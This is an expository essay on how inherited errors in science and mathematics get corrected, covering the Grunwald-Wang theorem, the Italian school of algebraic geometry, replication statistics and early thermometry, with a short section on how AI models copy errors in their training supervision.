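# How scientific fields overturn errors inherited from their teachers

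## What does it mean to correct a teacher when nobody has the answer key?

Scientists learn most of what they know from teachers, textbooks and earlier papers, and they check very little of it themselves. An inherited error is a false belief or faulty method that they pick up this way. For example, for 33 years starting in the 1920s, biologists taught that human cells have 48 chromosomes, when they have 46. Historians and philosophers of science study how scientists discover such errors and why some last for generations. AI researchers now have a practical interest in the same question, because AI models also learn from teachers who make mistakes.

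A school examiner grades against an answer key. The key is an example of ground truth, a correct answer that comes from outside the learning process and can be used to score a claim. A weather forecaster gets ground truth the next day, when it rains or stays dry. A student who suspects that a professor is wrong about an open research question has no ground truth to check, because the books in the library come from the same professors or from the people who taught them.

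Without an answer key, the student can still run an internal check, such as looking for a proof, a contradiction, or a disagreement between two methods. If an accountant adds a column of figures downwards, then upwards, and gets different totals, at least one total must be wrong, even if the accountant doesn't know the right one. But the check doesn't show where the mistake is, and matching totals won't reveal that someone copied a figure wrongly into the column.

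Asking several teachers may also help, depending on whether they make the same mistakes. If their errors are independent, meaning that different teachers err on different questions, the errors tend to cancel when the answers are pooled, as when five students copy a table from the board and each miscopies a different number. Pooling does not remove a shared error, which most teachers make in the same direction, as when all five students accurately copy a number that the lecturer wrote down wrong.

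Suppose five teachers each get one in five yes-or-no questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least three of them miss the same question, which happens about 6% of the time. If all five learned the same wrong answers from the same book, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single teacher. They also agree on every question, so a student can't detect the errors by comparing their answers. Inherited errors tend to be shared, because one textbook can reach a whole generation.

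### What could settle the matter

People use the phrase "no ground truth" for three different situations. In mathematics, an answer may be missing only because nobody has found the argument yet. A proof or counterexample would settle the question, and a student who doubts a textbook theorem can in principle work one out at a desk.

In the natural sciences, new measurements could usually settle the matter, though the instrument may not exist or nobody may have thought of the right experiment. In *To Err is Science*, the historian and philosopher of science Douglas Allchin describes the case of beriberi, which we now attribute to a lack of vitamin B1. Christiaan Eijkman began studying the disease in 1886, when germ theory was new, and he looked for a microbe. He found that chickens fed polished white rice developed a similar illness, and that the coating removed in polishing cured them. He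 and Hans Vordermann then surveyed about 280,000 prisoners in 100 prisons on Java and found that beriberi was associated with polished rice there too. Eijkman concluded that he had found the source of the germ and that the coating contained an antitoxin.

Eijkman's successor, Gerrit Grijns, thought instead that the polished rice lacked a nutrient. The prison figures fitted both explanations equally well, so Grijns tested other foods, looking for results that would fit one much better than the other. He found that diets of tapioca root or sago also caused beriberi, while a local bean cured or prevented it. Eijkman continued to defend the antitoxin explanation, and in 1929 he shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery of vitamins.

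Expert judgement is all we have for some questions, such as which of two essays is better or whether a translation catches the tone of the original. We can ask more judges, or ask the same judges to think harder and be consistent, but if they share a bias, there may be nothing outside their opinions to expose it.

The well-documented corrections come mostly from mathematics, physics, genetics and medicine, where a proof or measurement was possible even if nobody had it when the dispute began. They are good evidence about how people reach answers that can be proved or measured, but much weaker evidence about questions of pure judgement, because historians have trouble telling a correction from a change of fashion there.

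### Why students learn from textbooks at all

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian Thomas Kuhn gave the classic explanation of why scientists rely so heavily on textbooks, even if they contain errors. He used the term "normal science" for research that builds on past achievements which a scientific community accepts, for the time being, as its foundation. Without such a foundation, research goes badly. In the early eighteenth century there were almost as many theories of electricity as important experimenters, and before Newton each writer on optics had to rebuild the subject from the bottom. Once Benjamin Franklin's theory gave the electrical experimenters a common starting point, they could stop arguing about fundamentals and take on more precise and demanding work. Kuhn quotes Francis Bacon's maxim that "Truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion."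 People who hold a definite theory, even a partly wrong one, know what to expect, so they can notice when something else happens.

Textbooks produce that common starting point quickly. In Kuhn's account, science students rely mainly on them until the third or fourth year of graduate work, whereas students of history or philosophy read competing original works early and have to judge between them. Kuhn considered scientific training narrower and more rigid than any other, except perhaps orthodox theology, but immensely effective for solving problems within an accepted theory. Nye's *Kuhnian and Post-Kuhnian Views* quotes his harsher description of this training as "dogmatic initiation in a pre-established tradition of apprenticeship."

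Kuhn thought this training leaves scientists poorly prepared to find a fresh approach when the accepted theory is wrong, and that such an approach usually comes from someone young or new to the field. A community can still change its mind over a generation, even if many of its members never do. The physicist Max Planck put this more bluntly, remarking that new truths win as their opponents die.

A less visible harm is the loss of history. After a major change of theory, textbook authors keep the parts of older work that look like steps towards the current view and drop the rest. Chemistry textbooks, for instance, credit Robert Boyle with the definition of a chemical element, but he was paraphrasing a traditional definition to argue that no such elements exist. A student who never learns about abandoned theories or overruled objections gets little practice in doubting current theories.

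Allchin finds something similar in genetics. William Bateson, who championed Gregor Mendel's work in England, objected to treating dominance (the rule that one of two inherited traits masks the other) as a general principle. Thomas Hunt Morgan left it out of his summary of the theory of the gene. Textbook authors put it at the centre anyway, and Allchin suspects that reverence for Mendel protected it. Many geneticists dislike this argument, and the case is less clear than a wrong chromosome count because dominance does occur and the dispute is about how much importance to give it.

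Kuhn would have been uneasy with the phrase "inherited error". He held that discarded theories were no less scientific than current ones, and he doubted that a succession of theories brings anyone closer to the truth. But one of his examples shows why stubbornness is hard to condemn outright. John Dalton's atomic theory required a 2 to 1 ratio between the oxygen in the two oxides of copper. Joseph Proust, a fine experimentalist, had measured 1.47 to 1. Chemists accepted the theory anyway and spent most of another generation bringing the measurements into line with it. The theory turned out to be right, but with the same habits they would have spent that generation defending a wrong one.

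### Does science correct itself?

Allchin offers five historical observations against the usual view that science corrects itself. According to this view, scientists sooner or later expose mistakes by examining one another's work and repeating the important experiments.

Some errors last for decades without anyone noticing. From 1869 biologists described the viceroy butterfly as a palatable insect protected by its resemblance to the foul-tasting monarch, and nobody ran the obvious tests until the early 1990s, when the viceroy proved distasteful too. Scientists correct other errors by accident. Around 1661 Marcello Malpighi examined lungs under a microscope and saw the capillaries that were missing from William Harvey's account of the circulation, and he published the observation without mentioning Harvey. Allchin's third observation is the error cascade, in which each correction leaves the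 root mistake alone. As reports about animals came in, scientists who had believed that only humans use tools claimed instead that only humans make them, then that only humans teach their use, then that only humans plan ahead for it. An undetected error may also cause others. Robert Millikan used a wrong value for the viscosity of air to calculate the charge of the electron, and the resulting error carried over into further constants. Scientists also sometimes reject a correction, as physicians at first dismissed the idea that bacteria cause ulcers.

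Allchin picked these cases to make a point, so they don't show how common such failures are. Malpighi's case could even count in favour of science, since when many people study connected things, they will find some errors by chance. But the cases refute the idea that science corrects its errors automatically and on a predictable timetable.

Repeating experiments is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. For nearly twenty years biochemists searched for high-energy compounds that they believed passed energy to ATP, the molecule cells use as fuel. Allchin counts sixteen claims to have identified one. The compounds do not exist, yet in all but one of the cases he examined the results were reproducible. One laboratory reproduced another's finding and then traced it to radioactive iodine that the first team had failed to rinse out. Anyone who followed the original procedure would have got the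 same false signal.

John Ioannidis (2012), in *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting*, makes the argument in general form. Correction does not happen by default. Somebody has to attempt a replication, and the replication has to be free of whatever spoiled the original. Ioannidis sorts published findings into six outcomes, with rough shares for psychology as it stood in 2012:

| | Replication gets it right | Replication gets it wrong | Nobody tries |
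|---|---|---|---|
| Original finding true | Optimal: 1% at most | False nonreplication: far below 1% | Unconfirmed genuine discovery: 43% |
| Original finding false | Self-correcting: 1% at most | Perpetuated fallacy: 2% | Unchallenged fallacy: 53% |

The right-hand column is so full because researchers rarely tried to replicate earlier studies. Ioannidis relies on a count by Matthew Makel and colleagues, who searched the 100 most-cited psychology journals back to 1900 and classed 1.07% of the papers as replication attempts. Only 18% of those included a direct repetition of the original study. The rest tested the same idea more loosely, which makes it easier for investigators to get the result they expect.

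The 53% can be worked out by supposing that psychologists test 1,000 ideas and 100 are true. If a typical study has a 35% chance of detecting a real effect, 35 of the true ideas pass. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, 5% of the 900 false ideas, or 45, also pass. So 45 of the 80 positive findings, or 56%, are false, and subtracting the few that someone tries to replicate leaves about 53%. This result depends heavily on the guess that one idea in ten is true. If half were true, the same calculation would give 12.5%. Ioannidis, who also allows for bias in how researchers analyse and publish their data, puts the plausible range for unchallenged fallacies at 30% to 95%. His main point holds at any of these figures, because an error that nobody tests goes uncorrected. A field also can't count on the original investigators to correct their own errors, because individual scientists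 often cling to their earlier findings, according to *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, which draws on written statements by 13 researchers.

The historical evidence is also limited, whichever side uses it, because it includes only the errors that somebody eventually found. Stanford University's *Science Correcting Itself*, an online catalogue of overturned findings, invites investigators to send in more examples of successful correction. Such a list cannot include an error that everyone still believes. Averaging the lifetimes of known errors would therefore give too low a figure, because the longest-lived ones are missing. The evidence about methods has a similar gap. Historians can see which check exposed a mistake, but they rarely learn how often a student ran the same check on a real mistake and found nothing wrong.

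### How a model learns from its teachers

The AI models discussed here are programs containing adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Training means showing the program examples and gradually changing those numbers so that its output moves closer to what its teachers want. The teachers can be people or other models, and they can provide labels, demonstrations or ratings. A label is a short answer attached to an example, such as "spam" on an email. A demonstration is a complete piece of work to imitate, such as a written solution to an algebra problem. A rating is a score that a person or another model gives to the model's own attempt, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely.

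Flawed supervision is training data, labels or ratings that contain errors the trainer has not identified. For example, a hundred of a thousand worked solutions might be wrong, without anyone knowing which. Training pulls the model towards the wrong solutions just as it does towards the right ones.

What the model learns depends a good deal on whether the errors are independent or shared. If the people labelling animal photographs make mistakes at random, the rule that fits most of the labels is still the correct one, so the model can be more accurate than its labels. If they all mistake foxes for dogs, that error is as regular as anything else in the data, and the model learns it. Ratings add another problem, because a rater who cannot see what is wrong with an answer will score it as highly as a correct one.

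Models have one great advantage over historical cases for studying inherited errors. An experimenter can put known errors into the training material, withhold the answer key, and then count how many the model has copied. The count includes errors that were never corrected, which no history of science can count because nobody has yet identified them. The method works only for questions whose answers the experimenter already knows, which excludes those where only expert judgement is available.

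## How did students of mathematics find errors in what they were taught?

Mathematicians have taught one another false theorems for decades, though mathematics ought to be the easiest subject in which to correct a teacher, since a student can do it at a desk. In 1933 the German mathematician Wilhelm Grunwald published a false theorem in number theory. The American George Whaples published a second proof of it in 1942, and experts believed the theorem until a Princeton student refuted it in 1948.

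### The seminar at Princeton

Roquette (2005), in *The Brauer-Hasse-Noether theorem*, explains why Grunwald wrote his paper. Grunwald's supervisor, Helmut Hasse, had published a major theorem in algebra with Richard Brauer and Emmy Noether in 1932. Their proof was missing a step, which Hasse promised in a footnote to prove elsewhere. He apparently gave the job to Howard Engstrom, a visitor from Yale, who went home without finishing it. Hasse then noticed that the methods in Grunwald's doctoral thesis would supply the proof. Grunwald wrote it up and claimed a much stronger result than Hasse needed.

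Whaples simplified the difficult proof. In the spring of 1948, a student named Bill Mills presented the simplified version at a Princeton seminar run by Emil Artin, a leading number theorist who had worked with Whaples. John Tate, who had just switched from physics to mathematics, and Shianghaw Wang were in the audience. Some days later, Tate was in Artin's office when Wang came in with a counterexample to a lemma, an auxiliary result that the proof relied on. An hour or two later, Wang had a counterexample to the theorem itself. Artin and the students had all sat through one of the theorem's proofs without noticing an error. Tate recalled in a letter to Roquette that they were astonished that "a famous theorem with two published proofs" could be wrong.

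Wang wrote his 1949 dissertation, *On Grunwald's Theorem*, under Artin, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Shianghaw Wang* entry. The project's *Emil Artin* entry also lists Tate, who finished a year later. So Wang earned a doctorate with his correction. The theorem he corrected was not Artin's, though, so we can't tell from this case how Artin would have reacted to a student who contradicted one of Artin's theorems.

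### Why 16 is an exception

Wang's counterexample concerns a common way of testing whole numbers by their remainders. Squares leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 3, so 5 and 8, which leave 2, can't be squares. A number is a square "modulo" a prime if it leaves the same remainder as some square when divided by that prime. If a number is a square modulo every prime, or all but finitely many, then it is a perfect square. Mishra (2024), in *A Generalization of the Grunwald-Wang Theorem for nth Powers*, notes that elementary methods are enough to prove this. The same is true of cubes and every other power up to the seventh. Grunwald's theorem implies that it is true of all powers, but it fails for eighth powers.

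The number 16 is not the eighth power of any whole number, because 1⁸ is 1 and 2⁸ is already 256. It is not the eighth power of a fraction either, because multiplying a fraction in lowest terms by itself never gives a whole number. Now take any odd prime p. To show that 16 is an eighth power modulo p, we need a whole number x for which p divides x⁸ − 16. Luedtke (2013), in *The Grunwald-Wang Theorem*, factorises this expression:

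x⁸ − 16 = (x² − 2)(x² + 2)(x² − 2x + 2)(x² + 2x + 2)

It is enough for p to divide one of the four factors. It divides x² − 2 for some x if 2 is a square modulo p, and it divides x² + 2 for some x if −2 is a square. The factor x² − 2x + 2 equals (x − 1)² + 1, so p divides it for some x if −1 is a square.

At least one of −1, 2 and −2 is always a square modulo p. The reason is that the product of two non-squares modulo an odd prime is a square, much as the product of two negative numbers is positive. If −1 and 2 are both non-squares, then their product, −2, is a square. So 16 is an eighth power modulo every odd prime. Here is how it works for the first few:

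| Prime | Which of −1, 2, −2 is a square | A suitable x | Remainder of x⁸ | Remainder of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 11 | −2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 13 | −1 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 17 | all three | 6 | 16 | 16 |

Grunwald's theorem was about number fields, the number systems we get by adding solutions of polynomial equations, such as √2, to the rational numbers (the whole numbers and fractions). A number field's symmetries are the ways of exchanging the added numbers without disturbing the arithmetic, and the field is cyclic if repeating one symmetry produces them all, as with the rotations of a regular polygon. Grunwald claimed that if we pick finitely many primes and prescribe cyclic behaviour at each, there is always a cyclic field, no larger than necessary, that behaves as prescribed at all of them.

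Wang showed that no cyclic field with eight symmetries behaves in a certain simple way at the prime 2. Zhang (2017), in *The Grunwald–Wang Theorem and Isomorphic Radical Extensions*, proves this using the number 16. The proof assumes that such a field exists. For each prime, there is a test of whether a number is a "norm" from the field, and eighth powers always pass. The number 16 counts as an eighth power at every odd prime, so it passes at all of them. A law connecting the primes then implies that 16 also passes at 2. But in a field with this behaviour, a number passes at 2 only if the power of 2 in it is a multiple of 8. Since 16 is 2⁴, it fails the test, so the field cannot exist.

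### The step that failed

Roquette traces the mistake to a lemma in Grunwald's 1932 thesis, which Grunwald cited in the 1933 paper. The lemma involved a prime p, and Grunwald did not notice that p = 2 needed separate treatment. The case p = 2 is different because of the roots of unity, the solutions of xⁿ = 1. Lorenz and Roquette point out in *The theorem of Grunwald-Wang in the setting of valuation theory* that if n is a power of an odd prime, the field these solutions generate is cyclic. If n is 8 or a higher power of 2, the field they generate over the rational numbers is not cyclic.

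We can see the difference in ordinary arithmetic, because the symmetries of this field correspond to the remainders that share no factor with n, and combining symmetries corresponds to multiplying remainders. For n = 9, the remainders are 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8, and repeated multiplication by 2 produces all of them, in the order 2, 4, 8, 7, 5, 1. For n = 8, they are 1, 3, 5 and 7, and each of these multiplied by itself gives 1, so no single one can produce the rest.

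This is also why 16 is an eighth power modulo every odd prime but not the eighth power of a rational number. According to Zhang, the failure depends on the field of eighth roots of unity containing three smaller fields, which come from √−1, √2 and √−2. Modulo every odd prime, at least one of these square roots exists. A cyclic field with four symmetries would contain only one such smaller field, and 16 would then fail to be an eighth power modulo some primes.

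Whaples did not use some of Grunwald's most advanced methods, but he overlooked the same exception, so the second proof gave readers much less reason for confidence than it seemed to. Testing small examples wouldn't have helped much either, since there is no exception among squares, cubes and other powers up to the seventh.

The mathematicians who had relied on the theorem were alarmed, because the result of Brauer, Hasse and Noether might have been false too. Their result held because the weaker statement Hasse had needed is true in every case. Hasse and Wang independently published corrected versions of Grunwald's theorem in 1950. For rational numbers, as Mishra states the result, a number that is an nth power at almost every prime either is an nth power or, when 8 divides n, is 2^(n/2) times an nth power. The simplest exception for n = 8 is 2⁴, or 16. Hasse had been unhappy with the original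 proof for years, and in 1935 he wrote to the American algebraist Abraham Adrian Albert about ways to avoid "Grunwald's complicated existence theorem". He seems to have objected to the proof's heavy machinery rather than suspected that the theorem was false.

### A school that trusted its eyes

Wang could refute the lemma because Grunwald had stated it precisely. Students of algebraic geometry in Italy in the early twentieth century often had no such precise statement to refute. Algebraic geometry is the study of curves, surfaces and higher-dimensional shapes defined by polynomial equations, such as the circle x² + y² = 1. Its leading figures in Italy were Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and Francesco Severi, and their great achievement was to sort algebraic surfaces into a small number of types.

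*Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry* (De Toffoli and Fontanari, 2022) quotes Castelnuovo's description of how the Italian geometers worked. They imagined a large number of surfaces and sorted them into two groups: regular surfaces, which behaved as the theory of curves suggested, and irregular ones, which produced exceptions of all kinds. They guessed at properties that all the surfaces should share, tested the guesses on new examples, and only then looked for a proof.

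In an 1889 paper, Castelnuovo relied on the principle that the number of solutions to a geometrical problem stays the same when the figure moves into a special position. He told his readers that he had no proof, and argued that work based on an unproved principle benefits science if the author is open about it. Felix Klein proved the principle using topology in 1892, and Severi proved the algebraic version in 1921.

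Enriques cared less about proof. His student Fabio Conforto recalled a walk on which they discussed a statement they had tried and failed to prove. When Conforto said he could not see that it was true, Enriques pointed his stick at a little dog on a window sill and replied that, to him, this was like Conforto saying he couldn't see the dog. They found a way to include the statement in a book on rational surfaces, and Conforto wrote in 1947 that it perhaps still lacked a satisfactory proof.

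This reflected Enriques's view that teachers overemphasised small-scale logic, the examination of single inferences, relative to large-scale logic, a grasp of how a whole theory fits together. But if Conforto failed to see that the statement was true, he had no step to inspect. De Toffoli and Fontanari sympathise with Conforto and blame the weakness of the Italian school on this breakdown in communication.

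The Italian school of geometry gradually came to accept lower standards of proof, and by the 1930s and 1940s some of its published results were badly wrong. In 1946 Severi gave a formula for the largest possible number of nodes on a surface. A node is a sharp point like the one where the tips of two cones meet. For surfaces of degree 6, the formula gives 52. Beniamino Segre, another Italian geometer, pointed out that the formula was wrong, and mathematicians now know a surface of degree 6 with 65 nodes.

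### Zariski and Mumford

Oscar Zariski trained in the Italian school, taking his doctorate in Rome under Castelnuovo in 1924. He later moved to the United States, where he wrote a survey of the Italian work on surfaces. By the time it appeared in 1935, he had become dissatisfied with the proofs, and he began rebuilding the subject on abstract algebra. According to Dieudonné's *The Historical Development of Algebraic Geometry* (2018), Emmy Noether, Wolfgang Krull and Bartel van der Waerden had already begun to do geometry this way in Germany in the 1920s, and Zariski and André Weil took it up later.

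Algebra let students check results that had been justified by intuition. For example, the horizontal axis touches the parabola y = x² at a single point, which geometers count as two intersections. To justify that by intuition, we can move the line up slightly, so that it cuts the curve twice, and trust that the count doesn't change when we move it back. Castelnuovo used this sort of principle without proof. With algebra, a student who doubts the count can set y = 0 in the equation of the parabola, get x² = 0, and read the count from the exponent.

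Zariski's student David Mumford used modern methods to refute one of Severi's central claims, which concerned finite sets of points on a surface. Roughly speaking, Severi treated two sets as equivalent if a family of sets parametrised by a straight line connects them. In 1934 he claimed that a fixed, finite number of parameters is enough to distinguish all inequivalent sets. His theory rested on this equivalence, but he never managed to define it precisely, according to the biographical study *Francesco Severi* (2018). At the 1954 International Congress of Mathematicians in Amsterdam, Pierre Samuel attacked the theory in front of Weil, and Severi was unable to finish his talk.

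Mumford showed in 1968 that the claim fails for a large class of surfaces, those of positive geometric genus. Such a surface carries a two-form, a rule that assigns a kind of signed area to small patches. A set of n points on the surface has 2n degrees of freedom, because each point can move in two directions. The two-form gives zero along any family of equivalent sets, so such a family has at most n degrees of freedom. That leaves at least n to separate sets that are not equivalent. Since n can be arbitrarily large, no finite number of parameters is enough.

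Some of the Italians' important results were right. Mathematicians universally regard the classification of surfaces as a breakthrough, and Kunihiko Kodaira and others later confirmed it by modern methods. Another important theorem about surfaces was also true, though Enriques spent years trying to repair his proof of it. Severi deserves some credit for his own refutation, because he already had techniques that Mumford used to treat the problem correctly, according to *Francesco Severi*. The same study adds that Mumford was always rather hard on Severi, perhaps because Mumford's teacher, Zariski, was close to Enriques, who got on very badly with Severi.

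Strictness can also hold mathematics back. In 1952 Kurt Heegner published a solution to an old problem about number fields, but mathematicians did not accept it because it contained a gap. Harold Stark showed in 1969 that the gap could be filled. Enriques might have discovered much less if he had demanded a full proof at every stage. De Toffoli and Fontanari even allow that he could have defended his way of working as more rigorous, if rigour means whatever reliably gets mathematicians to the truth.

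That defence works for Enriques himself, if his vision was as good as he thought, but it does little for his students. Severi was also a gifted geometer who trusted his intuition, and readers could not tell from the two men's papers which claims were true. Intuition served the school well for discovering theorems, but it was a poor way to teach them because students had no means of testing the conclusions they received.

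### How long the errors lasted

Some mathematical errors have lasted much longer than Grunwald's:

| Claim | Published | Who found the error | Years | Was the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four colours are enough for any map | Kempe, 1879 | Heawood, 1890 | 11 | Yes |
| Grunwald's theorem | Grunwald, 1933 | Wang, 1948 | 15 | No |
| Dehn's lemma | Dehn, 1910 | Kneser, 1929 | 19 | Yes |
| Finitely many parameters for sets of points | Severi, 1934 | Mumford, 1968 | 34 | No |
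| All reduced diagrams of a knot have the same writhe | Little, 1900 | Perko, 1974 | 74 | No |
| Hilbert's 21st problem has a positive answer | Plemelj, 1908 | Bolibrukh, 1989 | 81 | No |

Alfred Kempe tried to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. He left out a country with at most five neighbours, coloured the rest, and then freed a colour for the missing country by swapping two colours along a chain of countries. When the missing country had five neighbours, he sometimes needed two swaps at once. Percy Heawood drew a map on which either swap works alone, but doing both gives neighbouring countries the same colour. Heawood's map can still be coloured with four colours, so it refuted Kempe's proof but not the theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976. The rest of Kempe's argument was enough to prove that any map can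 be coloured with five colours.

Max Dehn claimed that if a loop in a three-dimensional space is the edge of a disc that passes through itself only away from the edge, then the loop is also the edge of a disc that doesn't pass through itself. Hellmuth Kneser found a gap in Dehn's argument, and Christos Papakyriakopoulos proved the result, known as Dehn's lemma, in 1956.

The knot error misled the people who compiled tables of knots. Charles Newton Little believed that all diagrams of the same knot with no needless crossings have the same writhe, which is a signed count of the crossings. If this were true, two such diagrams with different writhes would have to show different knots. Kenneth Perko found that two entries with different writhes, listed next to each other in the tables for many years, were the same knot.

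Hilbert's 21st problem is to determine whether there is always a differential equation of a certain type whose solutions change in a prescribed way as we go around its singular points. Josip Plemelj answered yes, but Andrei Bolibrukh found a case in which no such equation exists.

An error can last for decades even when its refutation is easy to check. In 1798 Adrien-Marie Legendre claimed that 6 is not the sum of two cubes of rational numbers. Gabriel Lamé pointed out in 1865 that (37/21)³ + (17/21)³ = 6. Checking this takes only school arithmetic, but nobody seems to have tried these fractions in the 67 years after Legendre's claim.

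Whether the claim is false or merely has a bad proof also seems to matter little. The false theorems in the table did not generally fall sooner, even though a counterexample can expose a false theorem, while a gap in the proof of a true one comes to light only if someone reads the proof critically. The false claims lasted from 15 to 81 years, and the two true ones 11 and 19. But errors in proofs of true theorems are not always found sooner either. Henri Dulac's 1923 proof of a true theorem about differential equations had a serious gap that lasted until about 1980.

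Where the exception lies probably matters more. Grunwald's theorem first fails at eighth powers. Plemelj's claim is correct for systems of two equations, and Bolibrukh's counterexample uses three. People who tried the simplest cases would have become more confident in both. By contrast, Paul Mansion wrote in his 1887 textbook that if the Wronskian, a determinant built from several functions and their derivatives, is zero everywhere, the functions are linearly dependent. For two functions, this means that one is a constant multiple of the other. Two years later, Giuseppe Peano refuted the claim with x² and x|x|, which are among the first functions a sceptical reader might try. Their Wronskian is zero everywhere, but they are equal for positive x and opposite for negative x, so neither is a constant multiple of the other.

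Errors are also easier to find when a proof attracts attention. In June 1993, Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. An error was known by September, and Wiles corrected it in a 1995 paper. Few proofs get that kind of scrutiny, and historians can only guess how many people read Plemelj's proof critically before 1989. The six cases were picked because they are memorable, so they can't show how much each explanation contributes, but exceptions in unfamiliar places and a shortage of critical readers would together account for most of the long delays.

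### Checking without permission

Wang and Heawood each challenged a single step in a proof. Wang had a counterexample to the lemma before he had one to the theorem, and Heawood's map was a counterexample to one step in Kempe's argument. This approach works even when the theorem is true, and a senior colleague can't easily dismiss it. Anyone who doubted that 16 is an eighth power modulo every odd prime could check by multiplying out four brackets, so Artin could verify the claim without a laboratory and without relying on Wang's reputation.

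Conforto was in a weaker position because he could say only that he didn't see why the statement was true, and Enriques could answer that he did. A teacher can overrule a student who points out a gap in a proof more easily than one who has a counterexample, because the teacher may consider the missing step obvious. A student can sometimes strengthen the objection by showing that the proof relies on a contradiction. In 1973 John Britton published a 282-page attempt to solve Burnside's problem, a question about infinite groups, in which he assumed that he could choose certain numbers to satisfy a list of inequalities. Sergei Adian pointed out that the inequalities contradict one another, which invalidated the proof.

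Finding an error this way requires an author who states the steps clearly enough to test and a reader who bothers to test them. Everyone in Artin's seminar could have tried the lemma with p = 2, but apparently only Wang did. Vladimir Voevodsky, who found errors in his own published work, observed that mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust the author and the argument resembles others they know to be correct. Proofs that a computer can check reduce this problem, but in 1948 finding the error depended on one of the students going back to the lemma after the talk.

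## How can a measurement be corrected when there is no better instrument to check it against?

Wang refuted Grunwald's theorem with arithmetic that anyone could repeat at a desk. A wrong measurement is harder to expose, because we normally have to check it against other measurements. We can check a kitchen thermometer against a better laboratory one, but the people who made the first good thermometers had nothing better to compare them with. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes how they still came to trust and correct their instruments.

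### The thermometer circle

To make a thermometer, we can mark the height of a liquid column in melting ice as 0 and in boiling water as 100, then divide the distance between the marks into 100 equal steps. The steps are right only if the liquid expands by the same amount for every degree. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, gives the readings of three liquids calibrated in this way:

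| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The liquids agree at the ends because we made them agree there. In between, at most one of them can be right. To find out which, we would have to plot each liquid's volume against the true temperature and look for a straight line, but measuring the true temperature requires a thermometer we already trust. A good theory of heat might predict how mercury expands, but physicists would need thermometers to test the theory. In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, Chang recalls that he was completely stuck at this point, and that the book grew out of his attempt to get past it.

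Even the boiling point, one of the two marks used to set a thermometer's scale, was hard to fix. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) retells Chang's history of the problem. When the Royal Society appointed a committee on thermometers in 1776, the boiling points marked on the best instruments differed by several degrees Fahrenheit, partly because the boiling point varies with air pressure. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, which then reached 112.2°C before it boiled explosively. Experimenters eventually got a steadier mark by holding the thermometer in the steam instead of the water.

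De Luc also tried to test thermometers without already trusting one. He reasoned that if he mixed equal amounts of ice-cold and boiling water in an insulated vessel, the mixture's temperature must be exactly halfway between the two. He could then calculate the true temperature of a mixture and see which thermometer came closest. On his scale, water boiled at 80. In a mixture that he calculated to be at 40, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, olive oil 37.8, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. Mercury came closest, and he concluded that nature had given it to us for making thermometers.

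De Luc's calculation assumes that a given amount of water always needs the same heat to warm by one degree. John Dalton rejected this assumption in 1808, and his theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had thought. René-Just Haüy's theory implied that they were colder. Both men believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, which doesn't exist. Nobody could have settled their dispute with a thermometer, because they disagreed about which thermometer was accurate.

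### Regnault's test

In the 1840s the French experimentalist Victor Regnault stopped trying to show that any thermometer was correct and tested a weaker condition, whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. He called instruments that passed this test comparable. Because a physical quantity has only one value in a given situation, thermometers that disagree can't all be right. Regnault could therefore detect an error without knowing the true temperature.

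He made mercury thermometers from several kinds of glass, all agreeing at 0 and 100. He compared them with an air thermometer, in which the pressure of a trapped volume of air shows the temperature. The table gives the number of degrees by which each mercury thermometer read above or below the air thermometer, at five temperatures:

| Glass | Air at 150 | Air at 200 | Air at 250 | Air at 300 | Air at 350 |
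|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal | 0.4 above | 1.3 above | 3.0 above | 5.7 above | 10.5 above |
| Ordinary | 0.2 below | 0.3 below | 0.1 above | 1.1 above | 4.0 above |
| Green | 0.3 above | 0.8 above | 1.9 above | – | – |
| Swedish | 0.2 above | 0.5 above | 1.4 above | – | – |

In the hottest bath, two mercury thermometers differed by 6.5 degrees. Glass also expands when heated, and different kinds expand by different amounts, so the height of the column depends on the glass as well as the mercury. Physicists could have agreed to use one kind of glass, but they had no reason to think it would be the right one.

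The air thermometer did much better. Regnault filled one with air at a pressure of 763 millimetres of mercury and another at 583, and their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees up to about 340°C. He announced that he would use only air thermometers above 100°C.

Since the test assumed no theory of heat, neither Dalton's objection to De Luc nor Haüy's applies to it. Regnault had just discredited mercury thermometers, but he could still use them to measure the temperature of the air in the thin connecting tubes of his apparatus. The tubes held so little air that a small error there hardly changed the result, and mercury thermometers agree well at moderate temperatures.

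A comparability test doesn't always identify one best instrument. According to *High Temperatures*, an early twentieth-century handbook, Regnault found that air, hydrogen and carbon dioxide thermometers agreed to within about 0.2 degrees, which he took to be the limit of his accuracy. But when an air thermometer read 320.68, one filled with sulphur dioxide read 317.73. If the sulphur dioxide thermometers had also agreed among themselves, Regnault could not have chosen between the two types by comparability alone. He could also always have varied something else, such as the size of the bulb. As Granados Mateo points out, he had to judge for himself when the agreement was good enough to build on.

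### Using a standard to correct itself

Chang calls the solution epistemic iteration. Scientists adopt a standard they know is imperfect, investigate the world with it, and use what they learn to correct the standard. They repeat this in stages, each building on the one before, and aim to do better each time by some measure such as consistency or precision.

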